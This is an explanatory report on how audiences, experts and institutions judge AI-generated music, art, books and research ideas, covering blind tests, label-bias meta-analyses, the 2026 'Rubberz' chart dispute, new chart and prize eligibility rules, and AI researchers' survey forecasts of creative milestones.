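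*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a test in which twenty people with more than eleven years of musical education compared a real piece by Beethoven with an imitation. Nine picked the real piece as the human one, nine picked the imitation, and two were unsure. The paper treats the even split as strong evidence that experts can't tell them apart. But even if such musicians could identify the real Beethoven 65% of the time, a group of eighteen would give nine or fewer correct answers about one time in seven.

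How AI songs compare with human ones can also depend on how researchers obtain the AI songs. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the one that sounded more realistic, and the researchers converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Some AI systems rated above the human songs, but the rating for one generator, Udio, depended on which of its songs were used. Songs that the researchers had made with Udio scored 1,093, while Udio songs from an existing benchmark scored 887. By the usual formula, the newer set would win 77% of direct comparisons.

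Human and AI-generated music may differ in how well they convey emotion even when listeners can't tell which is which. In *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, 300 people tried to name the emotion that a piece was meant to convey. They recognised rage in 78.4% of cases when the music was human-made and 53.0% when it was AI-generated. The gap for grief was small, at 92.2% against 88.0%. A film director choosing music for a fight scene would care more about the gap for rage than about whether listeners could identify the maker.

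### Fifty pictures, chosen to be hard

Blind tests of pictures date back at least to 1966, when A. Michael Noll published an experiment in which people often couldn't tell a computer-made imitation of Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* from the original. In 2017 Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues built a program that learned the established styles of painting and was rewarded for making pictures that looked like art but fitted none of those styles. Viewers could not reliably distinguish its pictures from work shown at a leading contemporary art fair. Abstract pictures are easier for a machine to make convincing because they have no hands or faces to get wrong.

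The largest recent test was informal. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked 11,000 people to classify fifty pictures as human or AI, and published the results in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* The human pictures ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital art. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Alexander deliberately made the test difficult. He left out AI pictures with misshapen hands, garbled text or the glossy look associated with the image generator DALL-E, and human pictures with obvious giveaways, such as legible text or complicated wrestling poses. The score therefore shows how well his readers did on hard cases, and he warns that ordinary AI pictures have more errors. The scoring was also slightly generous because, according to *AI Art Turing Test*, a website that hosts a new version, Alexander didn't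 count skipped pictures, so people could raise their scores by skipping the ones they were unsure of.

Many of the mistakes came from judging by style. After Alexander adjusted for the true mix of human and AI pictures, people took 75% of nineteenth-century-style art to be human, but only 31% of digital art. Professional artists scored 66%, three more pictures out of fifty than the average person, and artists who hated AI art scored 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50, which nobody could plausibly do by luck. One artist who did well on the test told him that in real pictures "the details have logic to them".

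Alexander also asked people to name their favourite picture. Six of the ten most popular were by AI, including the top two. Even among the 1,278 people who said they loathed AI art, the top two were by AI. This is partly because viewers loved the Impressionist-style pictures, and only one of those was by a human. Without that category, human pictures took the top two places and AI had four of the top ten.

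van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, found a preference for AI under more controlled conditions. People who chose between a human artwork and one by DALL-E tended to prefer DALL-E's, while a separate group, asked which was which, did better than chance. So viewers can like AI pictures more even when there is a visible difference.

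A critic can reply that this only shows what most people like. Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, relays the argument that most of the AI pictures are kitsch and that people like kitsch. Davis made much the same complaint about readers of ChatGPT's verse. The objection is fair against the claim that AI makes better art, but not against a forecast that people will buy its pictures.

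### Research ideas before and after the work

A scientific idea can be new but impossible to carry out, so judges need to score novelty and feasibility separately. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, did this for research on prompting language models, where a small team can test an idea cheaply. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each within ten days. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics. Removing duplicates left only about 200 ideas per topic, which the program then ranked.

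The researchers then used a model to rewrite all the proposals in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the machine's prose. In a small check, experts trying to tell the two kinds apart were right exactly half the time. Two to four of the 79 expert reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the humans' 4.84, a statistically significant difference. For feasibility the AI scored 6.34 and the humans 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand, the AI's novelty score rose to 5.81 and its overall score to 5.34, compared with an overall score of 4.68 for the humans.

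The human writers were probably not at their best. Most thought up their ideas on the spot, and on average they ranked these in the top 43% of their own past ideas, barely above the median. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the researchers split them in half and compared the two halves' picks for best and worst ideas, the agreement was 56%, where chance is 50%. The same measure gives 66% to 72% for reviews of finished papers at large AI conferences.

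*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the scores held up when 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose a topic, received a random idea on it without knowing its source, and spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a four-page paper. New reviewers, who didn't know the source either, then scored the results.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
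|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's lead disappeared on every measure, including novelty, which one might have expected to stay the same. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 19 human and 24 AI projects the difference isn't significant. The AI ideas' scores did fall significantly more than the human ideas' scores. For most measures the reviewers' first scores were poor predictors of the later ones, and for AI ideas the first and later excitement scores were negatively correlated.

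*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that execution studies also test the person running the experiment. In this study, weaker execution probably doesn't explain the drop, because reviewers rated the code and the faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups. However, the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. *IdeaScientist* also cites three 2026 studies which found that greater novelty may reduce feasibility when people carry out the ideas.

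Reviewers and working scientists also seem to want different things. In the 2024 experiment, a proposal's overall score correlated with its novelty at 0.73 and with its feasibility at only 0.10. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The best predictor of whether a scientist would pursue a hypothesis was how likely they thought it was to be true, with a weight of 0.31, against 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Novelty presumably matters less to people who would have to spend a year on an idea. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower.

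AI judges rate the models' work more favorably than the experts do. Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate both kinds of hypothesis for novelty, and it gave the models' hypotheses 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that AI judges also preferred research questions written by models, while experts in the field preferred those from published papers.

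### The same work with two labels

So far the judges haven't known whether a human or an AI made the work. To measure how knowing this affects ratings, researchers show people the same work, randomly labeled "human" for some and "AI" for others. Because the work is identical, any difference in the ratings is a label effect. Researchers usually express it as Cohen's d, the average rating with the AI label minus the average with the human label, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

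de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the experiments on pictures. The AI label had a small negative effect on feelings and liking (94 effects from 27 studies), and a moderate one on how much meaning, skill and creativity people saw in a work (49 effects from 26 studies). It even had a small effect on basic perception, so that people saw the colours of the same picture as less vivid. That last result rests on only six studies.

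A larger analysis covers AI products and services of all kinds, from investment advice to entertainment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. At that size, the average person who thinks AI is involved gives a rating at about the 42nd percentile of the ratings for the human version. The average hides a lot of variation:

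| Condition | Average effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 |
| AI works largely on its own | −0.28 |
| AI has a limited role | −0.05 |
| Compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| Compared with a human non-expert | 0.01 |
| Each person rates both versions | −0.38 |
| Each person rates one version | −0.19 |
| Studies from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

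The penalty nearly vanishes when AI has a limited role. Similarly, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued art labelled as a collaboration less than human art but more than AI art. The penalty doubles when people rate both versions side by side, perhaps because the comparison draws attention to the label. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that a new study could find an effect anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the average to a particular song.

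De Rooij found a weaker bias among younger people, which might mean that it will fade, but Zehnle and colleagues found no relation with age. De Rooij also found stronger effects online than in laboratories and galleries. In an interview for *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), he adds that many experiments describe AI as an artist working alone, and that this may exaggerate the reaction because artists seldom use it that way.

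The bias may also be concentrated in certain people. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments in which 1,708 participants liked the same work less when it was labeled as AI-made, because they thought it less creative and felt less awe. According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the whole difference in one experiment came from people who believed that creativity is uniquely human.

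Music shows the same pattern. In Wu and Holmes's *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), 300 people listened to four piano arrangements of pieces by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, and to four AI pieces modelled on them. Half of each kind carried the wrong label. Listeners imagined a story 57% of the time for music labelled "human" and 50% for music labelled "AI", and the stories they imagined under the AI label were about 0.17 standard deviations less engaging. Whether a person had really composed the music made no significant difference.

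Hiding the source of a work doesn't stop judges from guessing at it, and their guesses may bias their ratings. Chang and Jing's musicians, who heard no labels, gave higher ratings to melodies they believed a person had written, even among the AI melodies. The belief may have raised the ratings, or the musicians may have credited a person with the melodies they liked. The experiment can't separate the two.

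### What the audience knows

Blind tests don't measure two things that affect a work's public reception: how many people know or suspect that AI made it, and how much they mind. As a rough model, a work's public lead over its human rivals equals its blind lead minus the label penalty multiplied by the share of the audience who believe AI made it. With a blind lead of 0.10 standard deviations and the average penalty of 0.21, the lead disappears when about 48% of the audience believe this. Some works have a blind lead larger than the label penalty, as the ChatGPT poems in Porter and Machery's experiment did.

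The model leaves out people who would never listen to the work, since participants in an experiment have to listen before they rate. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, and 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Some people must have said both, so it would be unwise to forecast sales from either answer. The rules for recognition can also change. In the same survey, 52% wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. The broadcaster DW reports that one such song was on its way to the top of a Billboard country chart that month.

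A forecaster therefore has to say what the audience will know. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a song that listeners can't tell from a Taylor Swift song. This describes a blind test, so the label effect doesn't matter. Whether an AI song will reach the top ten depends on the label effect if the song's origin is public, and much less if the uploader doesn't disclose it. The same recording could succeed in one case and fail in the other, so a question about the charts should state whether the AI's role must be public before the song charts.

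## Machine-made work in charts, bestseller lists and prizes

In the summer of 2026 a synth-pop single called "Rubberz" reached the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, while its singer was still denying that AI had made it. Anyone who had predicted an AI hit that year was probably right, but couldn't have shown it until August. By then the bodies that run the charts had begun deciding which AI songs were eligible to chart. Organisers of book, art and film prizes had been arguing over the same question since 2022.

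### "Rubberz"

Fenix Flexin is a founding member of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia. On 2 June an interviewer asked him whether his next single, which people had heard only in snippets, was AI. According to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026), he didn't deny it, but said he could understand why people thought so and traced the sound to the music his father used to play. He released the song on 5 June, and it spread quickly, helped by a performance video in which he seemed to be lip-syncing. When a commenter on the video raised AI, he replied "No sir". Complex quotes him as saying he "recorded same as all music I do", apart from some Auto-Tune, some reverb and a "fake uk accent".

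At the end of July the producer Medasin posted videos arguing that the music generator Treblo had made the whole track. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) summarises his evidence. He easily reproduced the vocal style in Treblo, and its output kept repeating lyrical motifs from "Rubberz". The filename of one early snippet also contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix Flexin responded by posting the song's stems, the separate tracks for voice, drums and so on that a producer would normally have from a studio session. Medasin then showed how easily software can split any finished song into stems, and Fenix Flexin eventually deleted his video.

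On 3 August Treblo released a tool that detects songs made with its own software. Stereogum uploaded "Rubberz" and got the result "Very likely Treblo". The company puts the tool's false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, which makes this strong evidence if the figure is right. If you had put the chance that the song came from Treblo at 5%, and the tool catches nine in ten Treblo songs, the result would move the odds from 19 to 1 against to about 474 to 1 in favour. But the false positive rate is Treblo's own figure, and the company gains publicity from having a hit made with its software. One of its founders, Ryan Tremblay, said that someone appeared to have used the model to find a sound that millions of people had connected with.

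Fenix Flexin backed down a few days later. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, quotes him telling a fan on Instagram, "Never said I didn't use AI". He said his earlier claim was that AI had nothing to do with the recording process, and added that he hadn't known which app was involved until they mixed the song. This is hard to reconcile with his reply in June.

Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts*, a column published after the admission, gives the song's peak as No. 58, eighteen places short of the Top 40. Both Defector and Stereogum call it the first AI record on the Hot 100. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an AI record, since many producers now use AI tools in the studio. Stereogum mentions that the last song on Charli XCX's new album used an AI-powered plugin, and few people would call that an AI song.

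How much Fenix Flexin contributed is still in dispute. Medasin thinks Fenix Flexin took a finished track from Treblo, split it into stems and recorded his own voice underneath to make it look real. Fenix Flexin says AI was one tool among several. Treblo's detector can't settle this, because it only tests whether Treblo's sound is in the file. It can't show who wrote the words or chose the result from among fifty others. We can be confident that AI generated much of what people heard, but not that it did everything.

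### Earlier songs on smaller charts

Several AI acts reached specialist Billboard charts in 2025. The best known was Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country singer whose "Walk My Walk" went to No. 1 on Billboard's chart of country downloads in November. Josh Antonuccio, a music industry specialist at Ohio University, considered this significant, though less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100 (Semancik, 2025, *Your new favorite band may be AI*). The downloads chart counts only purchases, and so few people still pay for downloads that a few thousand sales can put a country song at the top. The Hot 100 combines streams, radio play and sales across every genre. Billboard knew that Breaking Rust was an AI act and, according to Good Morning America, counted at least six such acts that had charted within a few months.

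Songs by Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, reached Billboard's gospel and R&B charts in September 2025. *AI Artists Just Crashed the Billboard Charts*, a blog post, reports that she peaked at No. 3 on the Hot Gospel Songs chart. Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and, with some help from other people, uses the generator Suno to turn them into songs. The term "AI artist" therefore covers acts that involve very different amounts of human work, and chart position doesn't measure how much.

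A folk-pop song by an act called Jacub topped Spotify's national ranking in Sweden but never entered the official chart. IFPI Sweden, the local branch of the record industry's international trade body, barred it in January 2026, saying it was mainly AI-generated. The headline of Milmo (2026), *Partly AI-Generated Folk-Pop Hit Barred from Sweden’s Official Charts*, calls it only partly so. The song's makers defended its writing, saying the song came from human songwriters and producers with a clear artistic vision, but the chart's objection was to the recording.

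### The charts change their rules

On 29 July 2026 eleven record companies, including the three largest, proposed principles for deciding which AI recordings may appear in official charts. IFPI (2026) adopted them the next day for the charts that it manages directly, in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. A compiler must leave out a recording made with generative AI if there is reason to believe that it fails any of six conditions:

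1. The AI service is properly authorised and lawful.
2. The recording is substantially human made.
3. It raises no concerns about manipulation, such as fake streams.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright and people's rights over their own voice and likeness.
5. Its release doesn't breach the AI service's terms.
6. Streaming platforms tell listeners about the AI where the law or industry standards require it.

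Only the second condition concerns how much a person did. A singer could sing every note herself and still lose her chart place because the backing came from an unlicensed generator. A compiler also needs only a reason to believe that a song fails, not proof, which favours exclusion in doubtful cases. If the Hot 100 had used these rules in June, the suspicions about "Rubberz" might have been enough to keep it out, although IFPI doesn't specify how strong the reason has to be.

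IFPI also listed 24 national chart programmes that it is working to extend the principles to, including the French, German and Swedish charts and South Korea's Circle Chart. The American and British charts aren't on either list.

The phrase "substantially human made" has no full definition yet, and Mixmag MENA notes that chart compilers may have to write the detailed standards themselves. The closest thing to a definition is a labelling standard that eight music organisations, including the Grammys, announced on 10 July. According to the definitions reproduced by ARIA, the Australian record industry's trade body, a recording is "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced all or the primary portion of its creative elements. A recording with an AI lead vocal or an AI performance of a key instrumental part would count, for example. A recording is "AI-Assisted" if people sang the lead and played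 the main instruments and AI supplied some of the other expressive elements. If Medasin is right about "Rubberz", it would be labelled "AI-Generated" despite the vocals layered underneath.

The standard leaves out lyrics and composition. Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, objects to this in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). A band could perform a song written entirely by a language model, and the record would need no label. Telisha Jones writes her own lyrics, but that doesn't count in her favour because an AI sings them. Canfield thinks the industry standardised the part it could check. AI audio leaves traces that a detector can find, but nobody has a forensic test for AI-written lyrics. Still, Apple Music has had a tag for AI composition since March, so a voluntary label was at least possible.

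The societies that collect songwriters' royalties are less strict. Canfield reports that ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada tell writers not to register fully AI-made works but accept partly AI-made ones. A song with one human verse might therefore earn royalties as a composition even if a chart bars its recording.

Australia was the first large market to apply the principles in public, prompted by the Queensland DJ Josh Fawaz's cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer". The recording spent four weeks at the top of the national airplay chart, according to The Music Network. After the broadcaster ABC investigated, Fawaz added credits for AI vocals and AI drums. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*, the song peaked at No. 2 in May on ARIA's chart for Australian singles, where it stayed for 16 weeks. It did not get as high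 on the main chart.

ARIA (2026) changed its code on 25 August, with effect from the chart dated 31 August. It announced that "wholly AI-generated tracks" would not be eligible, but the actual condition is much stricter, since a recording must be substantially human made. Fawaz's record had human songwriters and a human producer, so it is hardly "wholly" AI-generated, yet ARIA told CBC News that it did not meet the new requirements. ARIA can now also remove songs from past charts and ask for the return of No. 1 awards, though artists can appeal, so whether an AI song tops the Australian chart now depends on ARIA's rules as well as on listeners.

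Billboard has not followed ARIA's ban. On the day ARIA announced it, Billboard committed to identifying the songs on its charts that use AI, but set no rule on eligibility. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) says such songs can still chart in America, with a label. Billboard has already used Deezer's detector to find AI songs on its charts. Luminate, which supplies its chart data, will add its own labels later in 2026 to songs it has confirmed to be fully AI-created. Luminate warns that a missing label doesn't prove a song was made by humans, because it hasn't screened its whole database. "Rubberz" might not meet Luminate's definition of fully AI-created, because its mix includes some real singing.

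### Books

AI had already been used openly in literary publishing. In 2023 the American company Pushkin Industries published *Death of an Author*, a murder mystery by the Canadian novelist Stephen Marche under the name Aidan Marchine. Marche planned the plot, prompted ChatGPT and two other programs, and selected and arranged their output. He estimated that the programs wrote about 95% of the words, and the publisher advertised this. The book won no major prize, and reviewers judged it as an experiment. Dwight Garner of *The New York Times* thought it was arguably the first halfway readable AI novel.

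In January 2024 Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new writers, for the novel published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. The jury praised it as almost flawless. After winning, she said that about 5% of the text was copied word for word from ChatGPT. She later explained that those sentences were the answers a chatbot gives to characters in the story. She kept the prize, which seems reasonable, since a real chatbot's prose is a sensible choice for a fictional one. Many headlines described the novel as partly written by AI, which was true but misleading.

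Both percentages are shares of the words, which are a poor measure of who did the creative work. Marche wrote about a twentieth of his book's words, but he decided what happened in it, how it was told and which sentences to keep. The fine-tuned models that imitated admired authors chose the words for events that somebody else had decided. A rule that set a limit at, say, 50% of the text would treat Marche's novella as a machine's work even though he made those decisions.

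Later disputes have involved books whose authors did not advertise any use of AI. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one after readers alleged that the book contained AI text. Ballard had first self-published the novel and found readers online. She denied using AI and said that an acquaintance who edited the earlier version had used it. As with "Rubberz", the audience raised the suspicion first, and the credited creator said someone else had used AI.

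Some prize organisers have been stricter about AI-generated covers than the Akutagawa jury was about AI-generated text. New Zealand's Ockham awards disqualified two books of fiction, by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither, from the 2026 competition because their covers used AI images. Nobody suggested that AI had written any of the text. The organisers added the rule after the publisher had commissioned the covers, so it was too late to change them.

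In December 2025 the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which awards the Nebulas, announced that a work made partly with a language model could compete if the author disclosed it, leaving voters to decide how much that mattered. Members protested, and within days the association replaced the rule with a ban on works that a language model had written even in part, which would exclude a novel like Qudan's.

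None of these books tells us much about sales, for which the self-published fiction on Amazon is still the best evidence.

### Pictures

Visual art competitions had their first public scandal over AI in 2022, when Jason Allen won first prize in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He had used the image generator Midjourney and disclosed this in his entry. The judges hadn't known that Midjourney was AI, but said afterwards that they would have given him the prize anyway. The fair let the result stand. The category was for work made with digital technology, so the picture qualified.

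Allen later told the US Copyright Office that he had written at least 624 prompts to get the picture, before retouching it and enlarging it with other software. In 2023 the Office refused to register it because he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had produced. Keeping one picture from 624 rounds would give a very low curation coefficient, in Colton and Wiggins's term. But many rounds were revisions of earlier ones, so the figure is better evidence of Allen's persistence than of how often Midjourney failed.

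The German photographer Boris Eldagsen set out to test whether competitions were ready for AI. In 2023 his image of two women, *The Electrician*, won the creative category in the open competition of the Sony World Photography Awards. He had made it by prompting DALL-E 2 and then repeatedly having it fill in or extend parts of the picture. He refused the prize, arguing that AI images and photographs should not compete with each other. The organisers said he had told them before the announcement that AI was involved, and they had accepted the entry because the category welcomed experiment. They then removed the picture and accused him of trying to mislead them. Both sides agree that he had mentioned AI, so the organisers knowingly honoured a picture that used it, though perhaps without realising how much.

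The table puts these cases side by side.

| Work | Honour or success | Human share | When AI use became known | What the institution did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | First prize in a digital category, Colorado State Fair, 2022 | Prompting, selection, retouching | On the entry, though the judges missed it | Kept the award |
| *The Electrician* | Category win, Sony World Photography Awards, 2023 | Prompting, selection, editing | To the organisers before the announcement; to most of the public when he refused the prize | Removed the picture |
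| *Death of an Author* | Publication and reviews, 2023 | Plot, selection, about 5% of the words | Before publication | Sold it as an AI novella |
| *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* | Akutagawa Prize, 2024 | About 95% of the words | Just after the win | Kept the award |
| Xania Monet's songs | Billboard gospel and R&B charts, 2025 | Lyrics, some help with the songs | By the time they charted | Left them eligible |
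| "Walk My Walk" | No. 1, Billboard country downloads, 2025 | Unclear | While it was charting | Left it eligible |
| Jacub's song | Top of Spotify in Sweden | Disputed | By January 2026, after it became a hit | Barred it from the official chart |
| "Like a Prayer" | No. 2, ARIA's chart of Australian singles, 2026 | The song itself, production | July 2026, in the credits | Ruled it ineligible in August |
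| "Rubberz" | No. 58, Hot 100, 2026 | Disputed | Suspected before release; admitted in August | Promised labels, with no ban |
| *Shy Girl* | Contract with Hachette | Disputed | Accusations after self-publication | Cancelled or withdrew both editions |
| Two New Zealand books | Entry for the 2026 Ockham awards | All the text, but not the cover art | After submission | Disqualified them |

### What the big prizes allow

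The Grammys have the most carefully worded of the well-known rules. Since 2023 the Recording Academy has allowed only human creators to win and has barred works with no human authorship from every category. A work that contains AI material can compete if the human contribution is meaningful and "more than de minimis" (more than trivial). That contribution must also be to the part of the work that the category honours. A songwriting award requires meaningful human work on the words or music, and a performance award requires it on the performance.

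Under that rule, Jones's lyrics could presumably qualify a Xania Monet song for a songwriting award, while the AI vocal would count against it in a performance category. Chart eligibility depends only on the recording and has to be a single yes or no, and neither answer would fit her case.

The Beatles' "Now and Then", which won the Grammy for best rock performance in 2025, used AI software to extract John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape. The software generated no new singing, so the award did not break the Grammys' rule on AI. But a carelessly worded forecast of "a Grammy for a song made with AI" would have counted as correct.

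The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences was more permissive at first. In April 2025 it said that generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. A few weeks earlier Adrien Brody had won best actor for *The Brutalist*, although the film's editor had disclosed that AI adjusted some of the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. In May 2026 the Academy tightened its rules for acting and writing awards. A role is now eligible only if a human demonstrably performed it, with consent, and a screenplay must have a human author. A film full of AI-generated scenery can still win an Oscar.

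The Pulitzer board has asked entrants in its journalism categories to disclose AI use since the 2024 competition. Two of that year's winners did so. One was a series on missing Black women and girls in Chicago, whose reporters used machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct files, then did the reporting and wrote the articles themselves. If entrants are honest, a disclosure rule like this reveals uses that readers could never detect from the finished work. Fenix Flexin's fans, by comparison, learned about the use of AI only after two months.

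## Surveys, forecasting sites and bets on creative milestones

Forecasts of machine-made art go back at least to 1957, when the economist Herbert Simon made one. AI researchers as a group began putting dates on it in 2016, when *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey's 32 milestones included a *New York Times* bestseller and a song in the American Top 40.

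Other researchers were asked about the same two milestones in 2019, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the 2019 answers and recalculates the 2016 results. Scott Alexander tabulated the 2022 answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts, the research group that ran the last two surveys, gives a date of about 2030 for the bestseller. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues place the song between a task they date to 2028 and the bestseller.

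Each date below is the year by which the group gave the event an even chance.

| Survey | How the answers were combined | Bestseller | Top 40 song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Middle answer to "how many years?" | 2046 | 2026 |
| 2016 | Average of everyone's probabilities | 2049 | late 2027 |
| 2016 | One curve from median parameters | 2059 | 2039 |
| 2019 | Middle answer to "how many years?" | 2034 | about 2025 |
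| 2019 | Average of everyone's probabilities | 2035 | start of 2028 |
| 2019 | One curve from median parameters | 2034 | 2031 |
| 2022 | Middle answer to "how many years?" | 2032 | 2029 |
| 2023 | Average of everyone's probabilities | about 2030 | 2028 to 2030 |

Forecast dates for the bestseller milestone moved from the middle of the century to about 2030, whichever method one uses. Those for the song milestone hardly moved, and most fall in the second half of the 2020s.

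### Three dates from the same 27 people

Only 27 people answered the bestseller question in 2016, yet their answers have produced three different dates: 2046, 2049 and 2059.

Grace and colleagues asked 15 of the 27 respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a bestseller to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answer for 50% was 30 years, which gives 2046, the date in Alexander's table. His other 2016 dates fit the same set of answers (35 years for the Putnam mathematics competition, 5.5 years for folding laundry), so this is almost certainly where he got it. The other 12 respondents, whose answers Alexander's date leaves out, were asked for the chance of a bestseller within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median answers were 1%, 20% and 62%. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% after about 41 years, or around 2057.

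The original paper included every respondent. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, which gave a probability for every year. They then averaged these probabilities across respondents for each year, and the average reached 50% in 2049.

Zhang and colleagues got 2059 by combining the same curves differently. A gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and scale, and its mean is their product. The researchers took the median shape and the median scale across all the curves and drew a single curve from them. They cite evidence that this method forecasts more accurately and is less sensitive to outliers. It can also give odd results, because the two medians may come from different people.

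Suppose Ann's curve has shape 2 and scale 10, Bob's has shape 10 and scale 2, and Carol's has shape 10 and scale 10. Ann's and Bob's curves both have a mean of 20 years, and Carol's has a mean of 100. The median shape and median scale are both 10, so the combined curve has a mean of 100 years, although two of the three curves have a mean of 20.

The real data are less extreme, but the choice matters a good deal. Averaging the 2016 respondents' probabilities gives a Top 40 song a 25% chance by late 2020, while using the median parameters gives the same chance by late 2031.

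The choice of method also affects how much opinion appears to have changed. Zhang and colleagues report that the forecast date for the bestseller moved almost 25 years closer between 2016 and 2019, possibly because of advances in language models. With the original method it moved about 15 years closer, which is still a large change. They also describe the 2019 respondents as more optimistic about the song. With median parameters its date moves nearly eight years closer, but with the original method it barely moves, from late 2027 to the start of 2028. There is reason for caution about both changes, because in their own significance tests the one for the bestseller narrowly missed the usual threshold and the one for the song was nowhere near it.

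Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey. Only one of them had answered the bestseller question, and that person's forecast moved in the opposite direction, from 50 years in 2016 to 70 years in 2019.

### Could do it, or did it

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the question was what a top laboratory could do within a year if it chose to. The bestseller could be a novel or a short story, and only had to be "good enough" to make the list. The song had to be good enough for the Top 40, and the system had to output it as a complete audio file.

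Zhang and colleagues asked instead when the milestones would be "achieved and made public", because they wanted forecasts that someone could check. The novel had to reach the bestseller list and the song had to reach the Top 40. They reason that a milestone must be feasible before anyone achieves it, so if people give an earlier date for achievement than they once gave for feasibility, their beliefs must have changed. That is right for one person, but the surveys compared two small groups of different people, so some of the change could be chance. AI Impacts also warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 survey reworded so many questions that much of its data isn't directly comparable with the other surveys.

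"Rubberz" shows how much the wording matters. Its peak of No. 58 doesn't satisfy the 2019 question. Under the feasibility wording, someone could reasonably argue that music generators are already good enough, since a song's chart position also depends on marketing and the singer's following. Someone else could reply that no wholly machine-made song has reached the required chart position, so we don't know. Whether the song meets the requirement for a complete audio file depends on whether Medasin or Fenix Flexin is right about how much of it the generator made.

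The feasibility date also allows for a year of work. A forecaster who correctly predicted that a bestseller would become feasible in 2030 might not see the book until 2031 or later, after a publisher had edited, printed and sold it.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Half the respondents in these surveys gave years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed years. The second group's answers consistently imply later dates, though the two groups would agree on average if people had settled beliefs. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the first group gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, and the second group within 34. The researchers don't know which is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight.

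Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They describe the timelines from people who gave years as 57% shorter, but the correct figure appears to be 43%. Their model predicts the logarithm of the date and the coefficient is −0.57, so those timelines are e^−0.57, or about 0.57, times as long.

Alexander gives an example of how strange individual answers can be. People who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes said 2020, but people asked how likely this was by 2026 said 50%.

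Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. Thirty years is far enough off that nobody will hold you to it, and close enough that you don't sound like a pessimist. (The middle answer for the bestseller in 2016 was exactly thirty years.)

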